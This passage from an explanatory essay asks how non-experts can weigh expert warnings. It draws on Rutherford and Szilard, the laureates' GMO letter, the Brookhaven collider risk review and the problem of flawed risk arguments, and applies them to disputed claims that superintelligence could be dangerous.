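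The experts therefore predicted the pace of AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this does not show that they were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The participants who forecast best had no consistent opinion about long-term risks. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that by then the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9 percent, but both figures already look low.

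### Who has been right before

Goldman thinks a person's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get about whether to trust them. Only an expert can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe a century ahead, but anybody there on the day can see whether the expert was right. Most eminent scientists have no such record on the dangers of new technologies, so people quote famous anecdotes instead.

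People who warn about AI often cite Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anybody who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and within weeks had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, each of those could set off another atom, and the energy released would grow very quickly. He applied for a patent in 1934. Scientists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and in December 1942 Szilard was present when a reactor in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction.

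Rutherford was right that the method he knew used far more energy to fire particles at atoms than it got back, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one. He was the world's leading expert on the nucleus, so his mistake is a reason to doubt insiders who rule something out, and it has little bearing on outsiders. If anything, Szilard was the outsider, since he had worked mostly on thermodynamics, though he was still a physicist. People also remember the story because the expert was wrong, and they rarely retell the many cases in which a leading scientist dismissed a bad idea. Richard Smalley, for example, said we would never see self-copying nanobots, and he has been right so far.

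Laureates have also been right to reject a warning. In June 2016 more than 100 of them published a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against genetically modified crops, especially Golden Rice, which contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Richard Roberts, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can contain interruptions, led the effort. The signers wrote that there had never been a confirmed case of harm to people or animals from eating such crops. Their position was well supported. That spring a committee of the US National Academies had reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that the foods were less safe than others.

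Physicists and economists signed the letter as well as biologists. These outsiders were right, but they were accepting a conclusion that specialists had already reached, so a reader could have learned as much from the committee's review. They did defer to the right people, as Levy and Varley recommend. They had less evidence about Golden Rice itself. Some critics replied that the rice was late mainly because of poor yields, and whether that is true is a question about plant breeding.

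Outsiders have no comparable consensus on AI to defer to. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI are divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning about superintelligence and Yann LeCun dismissing the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a sign that the field is immature, and say that growing ever more powerful machines is especially unwise when experts can't agree on how they work. They advise readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves. They are right that such disagreement is no reason for comfort, but it is not evidence for their claim that everybody would die.

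### An analysis that others can check

Goldman lists arguments as the first kind of evidence. He admits that novices can't check most of the technical steps, but they can notice whether one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. A written analysis also gives specialists specific claims to criticize, which a signature does not.

Frank Wilczek has offered the public both. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start a new collider that would smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, to examine the possibility. They considered three kinds of disaster:

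- The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the planet. The four calculated that gravity would be far too weak at these energies.
- Empty space might turn out to be unstable, and a collision might tip it into a different state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. They replied that cosmic rays had already collided at much higher energies without doing this.
- The collisions might make a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. They showed that four separate conditions would all have to hold, and gave reasons to doubt each one.

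They added that heavy nuclei in cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it.

The four were hardly neutral, since physicists wanted the collider and Busza was leading one of its experiments. But readers did not have to trust them, because other physicists could look for mistakes. For example, the comparison with the Moon has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made in a collider could be almost still. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a different astronomical argument that avoided this problem.

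An analysis like this may still be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The risk from a mistaken argument is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times larger than the figure the physicists calculated. When an argument yields a very small probability, most of the remaining danger comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. It therefore helps to look for several independent arguments, as the physicists who examined the collider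 did, because a mistake in one is unlikely to affect the others.

Brookhaven started the collider in 2000 and no disaster followed. That is only weak support for the analysis, because a disaster would almost certainly not have happened even if the risk had been one in 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to alarming conclusions. The mirror-life report may also contain a mistake, and the true risk could then be much lower than its authors fear. Nobody has settled whether superintelligence is dangerous as firmly as the collider review settled its question. Wilczek and his colleagues could point to the Moon because something close to their experiment had already happened there naturally many times. Superintelligence has no such natural precedent, so people on both sides have to reason from weaker AI systems and disputed theories about how machines acquire goals.
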